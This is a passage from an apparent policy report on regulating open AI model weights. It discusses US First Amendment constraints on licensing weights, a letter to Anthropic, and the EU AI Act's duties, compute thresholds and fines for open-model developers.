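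If a court followed *Junger*, the government could restrict weights even if they had value as speech, but it would have to show that the restriction served an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and burdened speech no more than necessary. A rule limited to models that had failed a test of whether they help people make biological weapons would stand a good chance of being upheld. A ban on every model above a certain size would be harder to defend, because it would catch many harmless ones. A ban on a model no more dangerous than others the public could already download would also be harder to defend, because the government would struggle to show that it prevented any harm. Good evidence of marginal risk would therefore help the government defend a restriction in court, as well as decide whether to impose one.

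Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that nobody knows whether courts will treat weights as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible, because a court could strike down a system without them in the first lawsuit, perhaps just after officials had refused a licence for a dangerous model. The protections would also reduce the risk of officials punishing a company they disliked.

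Older cases indicate what such protections would involve. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them, the Supreme Court held that a censor has to decide quickly, go to court promptly to stop a showing, and prove there that the film is unprotected. For weights, this would mean published criteria, a fixed deadline, written reasons and a fast hearing in which the government had to prove the danger. Judges could see classified test results in private. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic had almost none of these features. It arrived without warning and set no deadline for a decision, and Anthropic could not point to any published standard that it had met or failed.

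Officials could never reverse a mistaken approval of an open model, so the law could let them seek more time when a test produces worrying results. They would have to ask a judge for it and could not extend the wait themselves.

### The European Union's duties for open models

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, does not ban developers from publishing weights or require them to get a licence first. It imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models but relaxes some of them for open-source models, unless a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

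An ordinary developer must write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on its model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, along with its weights and information about its architecture and use, is exempt from the documentation requirement but must still meet the other two.

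To qualify for this relief, a model needs a sufficiently open licence as well as public weights. Guidelines published in 2025 by the European Commission, the EU's executive, exclude licences that limit use to research, cap the number of users or require a separate commercial licence for certain uses. Muse Spark Open would therefore probably not qualify, though a small model under a fully permissive licence probably would.

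The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in the American rule of 2025. The developer can try to persuade the European Commission otherwise. Kimi K3.1 Pro would pass the EU threshold after about 16 trillion tokens of training. Moonshot used nearly that many to train the much smaller Kimi K2 in 2025, so the newer model is almost certainly above the threshold. Muse Glimmer would need about 56 trillion tokens to pass it.

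Above the threshold, developers of open and closed models have the same duties. They must test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that fails to do this up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with an annual turnover of €200 billion could be fined up to €6 billion, and a startup could be fined up to three times its annual turnover of €5 million.

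The EU's approach is nearly the opposite of the American rule of 2025, which controlled the strongest closed models and exempted all open ones. It is also stricter than the White House's voluntary framework, which reportedly exempts open models. A European regulator can ask how a developer tested its open model and why it considered the remaining risk acceptable. Most open-source developers publish weaker models and have few additional obligations.

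Some of the duties work less well once the weights are public. A developer will hear of a serious incident involving a private copy only if someone else reports it, and the Commission's power to demand that a developer withdraw or recall a model achieves little after publication. The Act can therefore reduce the danger of an open model mainly through what it requires developers to do before release. No provision expressly forbids a company to publish weights, but one that cannot show how it would keep the risk down after users have removed the safeguards has a strong legal reason not to.

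A fine is imposed only after the harm is done. The threat of one may well deter a large company from carelessness, but it is a weak safeguard against a model that helps someone start an epidemic, because no payment would make up for the deaths and the company might go out of business before paying.

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based and even if the model is free. Moonshot therefore has the same duties there as Meta. The Commission could threaten the billions Meta earns in Europe, but Moonshot has much less to lose. If Moonshot ignored a fine, the Commission's most practical remaining option would be to press European cloud companies to stop offering Moonshot's models.
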